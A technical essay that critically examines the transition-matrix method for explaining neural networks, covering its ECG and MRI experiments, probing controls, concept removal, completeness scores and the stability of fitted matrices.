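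The paper doesn't report the error in the word scores, which would be the counterpart of PSNR in the digit experiment. It compares highlighted words for one test article about saturated fat and disease. RoBERTa and the transition matrix both correctly classify the article as agreeing with its headline, and both give weight to words such as "saturated", "fat", "risk" and "disease". The paper calls these highlights attention weights from the penultimate layer, but the features in that layer aren't attached to individual words, so it's unclear how the researchers obtained the highlights. The researchers also list consistency across similar articles as something to check, but they present no results for it. Because the comparison covers only one article, it illustrates what an explanation might look like without showing how often the explanations are right.

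### Heartbeats

The medical experiments are a better test of the method's purpose because they use concept features that specialists already work with. In the first, Barmak and colleagues trained a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. Each input shows three consecutive heartbeats, and the network assigns the middle one to one of nine classes. Its test accuracy was 99.13%.

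The explanations concern one class, premature ventricular contractions (PVCs), which are early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Cardiologists chose three signs from clinical guidelines:

- The P wave, a small wave before a normal beat, is missing.
- The QRS complex, the sharp spike of the main contraction, is misshapen and lasts at least 120 milliseconds.
- A full compensatory pause follows. For example, if normal beats are 0.8 seconds apart and a PVC comes after 0.5 seconds, the next beat comes after 1.1 seconds, so the two intervals still add up to twice the normal one.

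The researchers measured the first and third signs with a software toolkit and trained a small neural network to measure the second. One of the three understandable features therefore comes from a model that itself needs checking.

To evaluate the result, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected if the two sets were unrelated but each kept its own class totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the invented table of fours and nines in the first section, Pₒ is 130/150, or 0.87. The true labels and the predictions both contain 100 fours and 50 nines, so Pₑ is (100 × 100 + 50 × 50) / 150², or 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.70, lower than the raw agreement.

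The kappa between the network's predictions and the database annotations is 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00). The kappa between the network's predictions and labels derived from the mapped features is 0.89 (0.85 to 0.93).

The abstract presents the 0.89 as agreement between the network and expert annotations, as does the abstract of the conference version by Radiuk and colleagues. According to the body of the journal paper, the network's agreement is 0.98 with the annotations and 0.89 with the labels from the mapped features. The abstract thus understates how well the network performs. A reader could also take the 0.89 as evidence that doctors confirmed the explanations, but no doctor rated an explanation in either experiment.

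A kappa of 0.89 is high and suggests that the mapped signs usually lead to the same label as the network's. But the paper doesn't explain how three estimated signs become one label, for example when only two are present. It also doesn't report accuracy for the individual signs, which a cardiologist would rely on when reading an explanation.

This omission matters because the signs are closely tied to the class. If PVCs nearly always show all three signs and other beats rarely do, each column of T can act as a PVC detector. The labels would then match the network's even if T couldn't distinguish a missing P wave from a wide QRS complex. In the previous section's synthetic example, T similarly placed samples in the right class but missed differences within it. To rule this out, the researchers could report how well T estimates each sign separately for PVCs and for other beats.

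Barmak and colleagues conclude that the experts' features can reliably replicate the network's decisions. To test that directly, they would have to apply the rules to the measured signs, because the mapped signs come from the network's own hidden features and may carry information about the class that the measured signs lack.

The way the researchers split the data could also inflate both kappas. The database contains recordings from only 47 people, and the paper doesn't say whether the test beats come from different people than the training beats. If the researchers split the beats at random, even the same heartbeat can appear in both training and test inputs, because each input includes the neighbouring beats.

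### Heart scans

The second medical experiment uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 100 patients for training and 50 for testing, from a public dataset with five classes. The explanations concern dilated cardiomyopathy (DCM), in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is enlarged and pumps weakly. The 20 concept features include the volumes of both ventricles, the mass of the heart muscle and the thickness of its wall.

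One of the most informative measures is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. A ventricle that holds 200 millilitres when full and 140 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60/200, or 30%. Under the experts' rules, a value below 45% is a sign of DCM.

Cardiologists determined the 20 values for each training patient, and the researchers fitted T and applied it to the test patients. Kappa was 0.87 between the network and the annotations, and 0.80 between the network and the labels from the mapped features. As in the ECG experiment, the paper doesn't describe how the estimated values produce a label, and it doesn't compare them with measured values for the test patients. We therefore don't know how accurately T estimates a test patient's ejection fraction, for example.

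There are far fewer training patients than hidden features, so a perfect fit to the training data would mean little and only the test results count. These come from 50 patients, too few for the precision the paper reports. It gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.84 for the second kappa, but a standard approximation gives about 0.63 to 0.97 for two classes of equal size, and the interval would be wider for a rarer class. If ten of the 50 patients had DCM, for example, two disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.88 and three would give about 0.81, so one patient could account for the difference between 0.87 and 0.80.

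The reported interval for the MRI data extends 0.04 to either side of the estimate, the same as for the ECG data. But if the 52,180 training beats are 80% of the ECG data, about 13,000 beats remain for testing, and the two intervals should differ greatly in width. The MRI interval could be narrower if the researchers counted image slices instead of patients, but slices of the same heart aren't independent evidence.

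The network also received scans in which the heart's structures were already outlined. A hospital could calculate volumes almost directly from these outlines, without T. The mapped values are useful only if they reveal something about the network, and for that we would need to know how they differ from the measured values.

### The case for the method

The researchers mainly argue that T gives a global explanation, meaning that one matrix covers all samples and classes. They contrast this with class activation mapping (CAM), which highlights the regions of an image that support a prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Both usually explain one prediction at a time. *Explainable Deep Learning* also presents the method as a tool for end users and earlier methods as tools for developers.

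T is quick to compute, works with any network whose hidden features are accessible and expresses its output in whatever terms the user chooses. But it maps hidden features to concepts and leaves out the step from concepts to class scores, so it isn't a global explanation of the network's decisions. CAM and SHAP address that step. They serve a different purpose, and T can't simply replace them. Barmak and colleagues themselves recommend using SHAP or a similar method, LIME, alongside T.

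The researchers also argue that the method scales well because a new task requires neither retraining the network nor developing another model. Avoiding retraining is a practical advantage over methods that build concepts into the network during training. But their own ECG experiment did require another model, a neural network that detects abnormal QRS complexes. Each new task also needs a list of concepts and a value of every concept for every training sample. Preparing these often takes the most work, and the researchers automated it for the ECG data because experts would have needed too much time.

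The experiments also don't test the claimed benefit for users. Barmak and colleagues define "understandable" as how well healthcare professionals can comprehend the model's decision-making, and say they assess this with kappa. But kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, which can match perfectly even if no doctor understands where either set came from.

According to *Explainable Deep Learning*, the method needs a network that separates the classes well, and an overly simple set of concept features will lose fidelity. The paper also describes its three datasets as a limited test and leaves regression tasks, in which a network predicts a quantity, to future work. In the medical paper, the researchers add that experts may disagree about which features matter and may measure them inconsistently, and that results may not carry over to other hospitals or patient groups. They also acknowledge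 that nonlinear relationships make a network hard to interpret even with a transition matrix.

The first version of *Explainable Deep Learning* sent to reviewers had only the MNIST and Iris experiments. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer called the method "weakly validated", and the reviewers asked for more datasets, other types of network and comparisons with existing explanation methods. The final paper adds the news experiment and RoBERTa, but it still doesn't compare T with another explanation method on the same task. Its comparison table for FNC-1 ranks systems by how well they detect stances, which is little evidence of how well any of them explains a decision.

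### Later applications

The later work comes from the same group. In 2026, Radiuk and colleagues published an extension that is meant to keep explanations consistent when an image rotates. They again used synthetic data and MNIST, and one reviewer objected that they compared the method mainly with the group's own earlier work.

The preprint *SEMTRA* reports a more demanding test. It maps 2,048 hidden features from ResNet-101, a widely used image network, to animal attributes such as "paws", "hooves" and "hunter". The images come from Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of 50 animal classes. The researchers corrected several weaknesses of the earlier experiments by centring the hidden features, including a constant term, adding a ridge penalty and repeating the analysis with five random seeds. The mean absolute error was 0.1295 on test images and 0.1292 on the images used for fitting, so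 T didn't overfit noticeably. The mean correlation between estimated and given attributes was 0.68.

However, the dataset assigns attributes to classes rather than individual images, so every photo of a given animal has the same values, even if its paws are hidden behind grass. T can therefore do well by identifying the class and returning its values. The same difficulty arises with the three signs of a PVC.

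A second test in *SEMTRA* partly answers this objection. The researchers fitted T to 40 classes, used it to estimate attributes for ten classes left out of the fit, and assigned each image to the class with the most similar attributes. This identified the right animal in 48.43% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing and 46.10% for an older attribute-based method. T can't have stored attribute values for classes that were absent from the fit, so it must capture relationships that carry over to new animals. In my view, this is the strongest evidence so far that a transition matrix can recover concepts rather than just class membership, although the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

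The preprint also compares T with two nonlinear maps. In this comparison, the linear map had a mean absolute error of 0.108, against 0.169 for a small neural network and 0.196 for a kernel method. This gives only limited support for linear maps, because the kernel method's estimates had a correlation of just 0.12 with the given attributes. The researchers blame severe overfitting, so a better-tuned version might have done much better.

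The researchers then turned the estimated attributes into if-then rules for classifying the animals. The rules applied to 86.40% of the test images and were right for 40.73% of those, while the classifier they were meant to explain had an accuracy of 70.93%. The steps from hidden features to rules therefore lost much of what the classifier relied on.

No independent group appears to have replicated any of these experiments or applied the method under this name. The MNIST experiment would be easy to replicate because the data are public and the paper lists the network's layers. A replication could also include an untrained network, which the original experiment lacks.

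## Does an accurate mapping show that the network uses the concept?

An accurate mapping shows that the hidden features contain enough information to estimate the concept, but only if the mapping is accurate on new samples. It doesn't show that training taught the network to compute the concept or that the network's decisions depend on it, and each of those claims needs its own test.

A mapping can be accurate even when the network doesn't use the concept. Suppose a network has two hidden features, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is the class score and a₂ is the concept. Least squares then gives T as the column (0, 1), which estimates the concept without error for every sample, including new ones. For images with hidden features (3, 1) and (3, 9), T gives the correct concept values, 1 and 9, but both images have a class score of 3. Any explanation that attributes the score to the concept would be wrong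 about both images.

The example is artificial, but trained networks do carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite earlier experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that played no part in solving their task.

A concept can also be readable for reasons unrelated to training. As with the MNIST reconstructions, the network's architecture alone may preserve the information.

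### Fitting random numbers

If there are more hidden features than samples, a good fit to those samples isn't even evidence that the concept is readable. Suppose that A has m rows, one per sample, and that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Then AAᵀ has an inverse, and the pseudo-inverse takes the form

A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying by A from the left gives

AA⁺ = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ = I

and the estimates for the fitted samples are therefore

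AT = AA⁺B = B

The fit is perfect, and the derivation uses no property of B. For example, suppose two samples have hidden features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a random number generator supplies their "concept" values, 7 and −4. The formula gives T = (6, −5, 1), and the estimates are 6 + 1 = 7 and −5 + 1 = −4.

In the MRI experiment of Barmak and colleagues, A had 100 rows and 1,024 columns. Unless one patient's hidden features were an exact weighted sum of the others', T reproduced all 20 heart measurements of every training patient without error. T could have been fitted just as exactly to unrelated numbers, such as the patients' telephone numbers. The two cases can be told apart only by testing T on new patients, whose telephone numbers it could not predict.

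Having more samples than hidden features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With k hidden features, the estimates for m samples can vary in at most k independent ways, so T reproduces on average up to k/m of the variation even in random numbers. This upper limit is about 5% for the MNIST experiment, 8% for the news articles and 16% for the heartbeats.

### Random labels as a control

Even if T is accurate on new samples in the heartbeat and animal experiments, it might estimate a concept just by recognising the class. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, faced the same problem with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden features of ELMo, a language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score well by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

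To measure how much a probe can memorise, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the 45 in use and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the language links a word to its random tag, so a probe can predict the tag only by memorising it. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. This favours keeping T linear, although 71.2% on meaningless tags is also high. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 reduced its accuracy on the random tags to 64.0% and on the real tags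 by only 0.2 points. Weight decay, which penalises large weights as ridge does, also made some probes more selective.

A control has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning succeeds. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes outperformed the shuffled-label control.

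The class is usually the information that a transition matrix can exploit. To test for this, researchers could give each animal a made-up attribute, fit a column of T to it, and compare its accuracy with that of "paws". The test on ten unseen animals in *SEMTRA* serves a similar purpose, since a made-up attribute can't carry over to a new animal. For the ECG data, researchers could shuffle the measured signs among the premature beats. If T fitted the shuffled signs as well as the real ones, it would be detecting only the class.

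*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is relatively trivial, rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble natural language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random tag never changes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control result contradicted other evidence. A probe that had looked the most selective in earlier tests scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective. The likely reason is that hidden features identify the word, which helps the probe predict its random tag. Control accuracy thus depends on the features as well as the probe.

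*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden features. Memorising labels takes extra bits, so a probe that does so scores worse even when its accuracy is high. Despite these objections, it is still unsafe to report accuracy without a control.

### Comparing with an untrained network

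Hewitt and Liang also ran their linear probe on a network whose upper part had random weights. It kept ELMo's trained representation of each single word but had learned nothing about combining words into sentences. The figures are percentages, except that selectivity is in percentage points:

| Hidden features | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained upper part | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
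| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The random network in the first row comes within 0.3 points of the second layer's 96.6%, so that accuracy is not strong evidence that the second layer had learned grammar. But random tags are about ten points harder to predict from the second layer than from the random network, which suggests that a probe on the second layer depends less on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second layer does contain something learned from context, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

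The same comparison gave a clearer result for a harder task, identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically. The probe reached 79.9% accuracy with the random network and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer, so training added about ten percentage points.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden features genuinely encode a property. The untrained network in the table also has a selectivity of more than 20 points, so the table supports that reading only if "encode" doesn't imply "learned". A researcher who wants to claim that the network computes a concept needs both the control task and the untrained baseline, and the MNIST reconstructions have neither.

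### Removing a concept

To find out whether a decision depends on a concept, one can delete the concept from the hidden features and see whether the decision changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. If w is the probe's weight vector and h the hidden features, removing one direction means replacing h with

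h − (wᵀh / wᵀw) w

after which the probe's output is the same for every input.

Removing directions damages a network whatever they contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
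| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

A real network provides a case like the counterexample at the beginning of this section. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet the network predicts words slightly better when this information is removed. Removing part of speech lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than random removal does. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal hurt prediction, though six is a small number for such a test.

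The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves only 30, and removing as many at random does nearly as much harm. The finding about phrases comes only from runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as during BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered performance by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, both slightly more than random removal did. BERT may therefore make a little use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

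Applying the test to T by removing the direction given by one of its columns can miss a concept that the network uses. Take the earlier network in which hidden feature 1 stores slant plus roundness and hidden feature 2 stores roundness, so that T's column for slant is (1, −1). Let the class score be the sum of the two features, which is slant plus twice the roundness. Removing the direction (1, −1) replaces both features with their average, which leaves the class score unchanged. The test would suggest that the network doesn't use slant, although raising slant by one unit raises the score by one. If slant and roundness vary independently, the average still contains some information about slant. A second probe would find this information, and removing the probe's direction would also remove the score. This is why Elazar and colleagues repeat the procedure.

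But repeating the removal can make a network appear to use a concept that it doesn't use. In the counterexample with class score a₁ and concept a₂, suppose the two features tend to rise together. After a₂ is removed, a probe can still partly predict the concept from a₁. The procedure then removes a₁ as well, and the score collapses even though the network never used the concept. Elazar and colleagues partly control for this by giving the network the correct value of the removed property, retraining the later layers and checking whether performance recovers. For part of speech, it recovered to 97.26%.

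More recent experiments confirm that a probe can read information the network doesn't use and can miss information it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image. This type of network keeps separate hidden features for each patch of the image, plus a summary from which it takes its answer. Huang and Chang copied hidden features from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's features did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the features of an object's patch from an image with two objects into the same place in an image with one changed the answer from one to two.

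The design partly explains the result in the final layers, because by then little information can still pass from the patches to the summary. The result in the middle layers is more troubling for anyone who relies on T, because it means a concept that T estimates badly may still affect the output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that detects whether a language model, Gemma 2, will call a statement true or false when instructed to lie. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden state into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted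 heavily and 1% for random ones.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears from those figures. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Both lists also included only features to which the answer was sensitive, so it isn't surprising that removing them changed more answers. The more useful point for readers of T is that a large entry means little if the hidden feature is rarely active. Removing features chosen by weight and activation together changed 17.6% of answers, almost three times as many as removing features chosen by weight alone.

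Sparse autoencoders don't settle whether the network uses the concept. Tiwari and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 in which they didn't consistently improve on ordinary probes, and better scores on their usual quality measures didn't reliably lead to better results in practical tests.

### Are the concepts sufficient?

Removal tests one concept at a time. A separate question is whether a whole set of concepts contains everything the decision needs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They keep only an input's concept scores, train a small network to convert them back into hidden features, and pass the result through the original network's remaining layers. Then

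completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

A completeness score of 1 means that the concepts alone are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If the network is 90% accurate and guessing is 50% accurate, that score means the four concepts alone give about 89% accuracy.

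The completeness score also shows why one can't always judge concepts separately. Suppose an output is "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises completeness to 1. TCAV, a widely used method that measures how much a class score changes along a concept's direction, can miss such concepts because it assumes a roughly linear effect.

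In the news experiment, completeness would be 1 even for a random matrix, because 1,024 word scores can preserve all 768 hidden features. Completeness is informative only when there are too few concepts to preserve all the hidden features, as with the 20 heart measurements or the three ECG signs.

A high completeness score still doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. If a₁ and a₂ nearly always rise and fall together, the unused concept a₂ predicts the class score well and looks complete. Three estimated ECG signs that all merely detect the class would look complete too, so researchers should report completeness next to the accuracy of each concept. Yeh and colleagues added a more direct check by appending short passages typical of a concept to test reviews. Passages for the most negative concept reduced the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and those for the most positive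 raised it to 0.678. The network therefore responds to such passages, though wording like "wasting my time" would probably sway any review classifier.

### A linear map into the space of CLIP

Among methods tested in larger experiments, the one most similar to the transition matrix comes from *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023). It also fits a linear map by least squares, but it includes a constant term and maps to the hidden features of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. A researcher can type "red food", have CLIP convert the phrase into a vector, and measure how closely an image's mapped features match it. This avoids the most laborious part of building T, which is measuring every concept for every sample.

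Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map on the training images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and evaluated it on the test images. In many pairs of models, the map accounted for over 60% of the variation in the target features. They also passed the mapped features to the target model's own classifier, which had not been trained on them. The news experiment lacked this test, which is strict because an unchanged classifier can't adapt to errors in the mapping. The map worked less well when mapping from fewer features to more, which is the direction of T in both the MNIST and the news experiments.

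In one test, networks trained without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most networks did little better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks may not represent what distinguishes digits. But the map was trained on photographs in which digits are rare, so the map could be causing the poor results.

In another experiment directly relevant to T, they scored images for 28 attributes and trained a linear classifier on those scores alone. Its accuracy was 93.8%, close to the 94.5% of a classifier given the true attributes. The attribute scores were much less accurate. An image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Such moderately accurate scores can hardly support classification this good through the attributes alone, so they probably carry information about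 the class that is unrelated to their names. An explanation such as "the score for wings was high" may therefore sound more meaningful than it is.

These experiments support the claim that networks contain many readable concepts beyond their training labels, but they don't show that the networks use those concepts. One experiment comes closer because it starts from the weights a network applies to its hidden features to score a class. After mapping these weights into CLIP's space, the researchers had a language model name each class in a single word. Human judges found the word relevant in 92% to 95% of cases. However, the word only describes the class and doesn't show which attributes the network uses to recognise it.

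### Translating and reasoning in either order

A proposal from 2026 turns the question into a condition on the whole explanation. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call it inference equivariance. Suppose a model computes an output from its features, and a person wants to follow along. The person can let the model finish and translate its output into words. Or the person can translate the features into words first and reason from there. The model is interpretable to that person only if both routes always lead to the same answer. In symbols, with m for the model, h for the person's reasoning and τ for the translation,

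h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example. A model receives two numbers for an object, 0 and 0, and outputs 1, which translates to "even". If the inputs are translated instead, the two zeros become "not a one" and "not red", and a person looking at a zero would also conclude "even".

For a transition matrix, T translates the hidden features, and the experts' rules represent the person's reasoning. In the medical experiments, the kappa between the network's predictions and the labels from the mapped features measures how well these two routes agree. The 2025 paper allows for degrees of interpretability when the routes agree on only some inputs, so a high kappa is evidence of partial interpretability in this sense.

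The condition also rules out the counterexample, as long as a₁ and a₂ are unrelated. Knowing only a₂ isn't enough to work out a score that depends on a₁, so the routes disagree. If the two features rise and fall together in the test data, the routes agree and the unused concept meets the condition.

The 2026 paper treats the ability to predict outputs as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that nobody can check every input. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰. That is far too many to test, though both papers are wrong to put it above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Agreement on a sample of inputs therefore does not guarantee agreement on the rest.

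Another reason is that a translation can be unsound. Barbiero and colleagues require a translated concept to pick out the same objects as the original, so that the objects a model labels "red" are the ones a person calls red. For the ECG network, T would have to mark a wide QRS complex in exactly the beats that have one. A kappa computed on the final labels can't test this.

### What readable information is good for

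An accurate mapping can be useful even without proof that the network uses the concept. If a hospital shares a network's hidden features with another institution, and T can estimate a patient's sex or age from them, the features disclose that information whether or not the original network used it. Engineers also often keep a trained network and replace only its last layer for a new task. The new layer can use anything readable in the penultimate one, so engineers can check which concepts are readable there to see what the new model might rely on.

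Readable information can also help locate a fault. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a language model chose the wrong answer from a list. In one set of tests, a linear probe on the final layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases, compared with about 2% by chance. The information had reached the final layer, so an engineer would look for the fault in how the model selects its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly compares a probe's reading with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, using questions about cause and effect.

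A mapping can also be used to monitor data, and this use doesn't depend on how the network decides. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes on which ImageNet networks do badly. Scores for "indoors" were clearly higher in ObjectNet. An operator can see from this that the new images differ from the old ones in a way people can name, although it doesn't prove that the indoor setting causes the errors.

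An audit is less reliable when it finds nothing. T detects only linear relationships, and the middle layers of the counting network affected its answers through information that a linear probe could barely recover. If an auditor can't estimate a patient's sex from the hidden features, the network may still use it.

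## Does the explanation stay the same when the data, the features or the input change?

The estimates a transition matrix produces are usually more stable than its entries. Expressing the same hidden features along different axes can change the entries without changing any estimate. A different dataset can change both. Ordinary least squares also does not guarantee that the explanation rotates when the input image is rotated.

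### Rewriting the hidden features

Take any invertible matrix R. Replace the hidden features A by AR, and the weights W of the last layer by R⁻¹W. The class scores don't change, because

(AR)(R⁻¹W) = AW

If A has full column rank, the new transition matrix is

(RᵀAᵀAR)⁻¹RᵀAᵀB = R⁻¹(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB = R⁻¹T

The estimates are then (AR)(R⁻¹T) = AT, the same as before. Only the entries of T differ.

For example, suppose a network stores a digit's slant in hidden feature 1 and its roundness in hidden feature 2, and that its score for "nine" is twice the slant plus the roundness. A second network stores slant plus roundness in feature 1 and roundness in feature 2. The first two columns below are T, and the third holds the weights of the last layer:

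| | Slant | Roundness | Score for nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First network, feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second network, feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second network, feature 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

An image with a slant of 3 and a roundness of 1 has hidden features (3, 1) in the first network and (4, 1) in the second. Both networks give it a score of 7, and both matrices recover its slant and roundness exactly. But the entry that links feature 2 to slant is 0 in the first network's matrix and −1 in the second's.

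Comparing T with the weights of the last layer doesn't help either. Raising the roundness by one unit raises the score for a nine by one in both networks. But the dot product of the roundness column and the score column, which one might use to check whether roundness favours a nine, is 1 for the first network and −1 for the second.

An engineer can make such a change in any network by inserting an extra linear layer, but training may also produce it. *Explainable Deep Learning* uses a network that sets negative values to zero, which limits the choice of axes. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, limit it less. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), independently trained transformers compute the same function with internal features that differ by a random rotation. One fitted matrix per pair of models was enough to transfer labelled features from one to the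 other. The tests range from a two-layer model to Pythia-70m, which is still tiny by current standards. If the result holds more widely, an analyst couldn't reuse T unchanged on a retrained copy of a network, but could convert it with the fitted rotation instead of measuring every concept again.

If A lacks full column rank, even the estimates can change. There is then a nonzero matrix N with AN = 0, so

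A(T + N) = AT

and T + N fits the samples exactly as well as T. In the random-number example of the previous section, two samples with hidden features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) had the values 7 and −4, and the pseudo-inverse gave T = (6, −5, 1). Adding (1, 1, −1) gives (7, −4, 0), which fits both samples too. For a new sample (1, 1, 0), however, the first matrix gives an estimate of 1 and the second gives 3. The two agree only on new samples that are weighted sums of the fitted ones.

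The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest solution, which depends on the features' units. Suppose we multiply the third feature by ten and divide its weight in the last layer by ten. The network's predictions stay the same, but the pseudo-inverse now gives about (5.51, −5.49, 0.15), and the estimate for the new sample falls from 1 to 0.015. The MRI experiment of Barmak and colleagues has this weakness. With 100 patients and 1,024 hidden features, the data leave at least 924 independent directions undetermined for each heart measurement, so the estimates for new patients depend partly on the scale of features that have no natural unit.

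### Drawing different samples

The bootstrap is a simple way to see how much T depends on the choice of samples. The analyst draws m samples at random from the original m, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each resample must use the same rows of A and B. After refitting T on perhaps a thousand resamples, the analyst reports the range of the middle 95% of each entry's values. If the samples come in groups, such as several heartbeats from each person, the analyst should draw whole people instead of single beats.

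The three samples from the section on computing T give only 27 possible draws, so we can list them all. The original weights were 4/3 and 1/3.

| Samples in the draw | Number of draws | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 4/3 and 1/3 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 and 0 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 1 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 0 |
| One sample three times | 3 | 1 and 0, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |

The weight of hidden feature 2 varies too much across the 27 draws to support a conclusion. It is 0 in 14 of them and 1 in another 7.

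A narrow interval is less informative than a wide one. If two hidden features are identical, the pseudo-inverse splits their combined weight evenly in every draw. The intervals then show how much the combined weight varies, but not that the data can't determine the split. The published experiments don't give such intervals for the entries of T. *SEMTRA* reports a spread of 0.0016 in its error over five random seeds, but the two errors it gives for the linear map, 0.1295 and 0.1076, differ by about 14 times that amount, presumably because they come from different settings.

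Research on concept activation vectors (CAVs) has examined the effect of sampling in more detail. A CAV is the direction of a concept in the space of hidden features. Analysts usually obtain it by training a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, text, tables and mixed data show the same pattern. But the proof treats the concept examples as fixed. A widely used collection of labelled images has about 50 examples per concept on average, and adding random images does not reduce the error from having so few.

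A more stable CAV doesn't guarantee a more stable TCAV score. TCAV uses the CAV to compute a sensitivity for each image, the rate at which the class score changes in that direction, and reports the share of images with a positive sensitivity. Wenkmann and Garreau describe how a score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next. If the true sensitivity is zero, more data makes the random error smaller, but the error is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The problem is worst in the penultimate layer, where T is usually fitted. There the class score is a weighted sum of the hidden features, so all images have the same sensitivity and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

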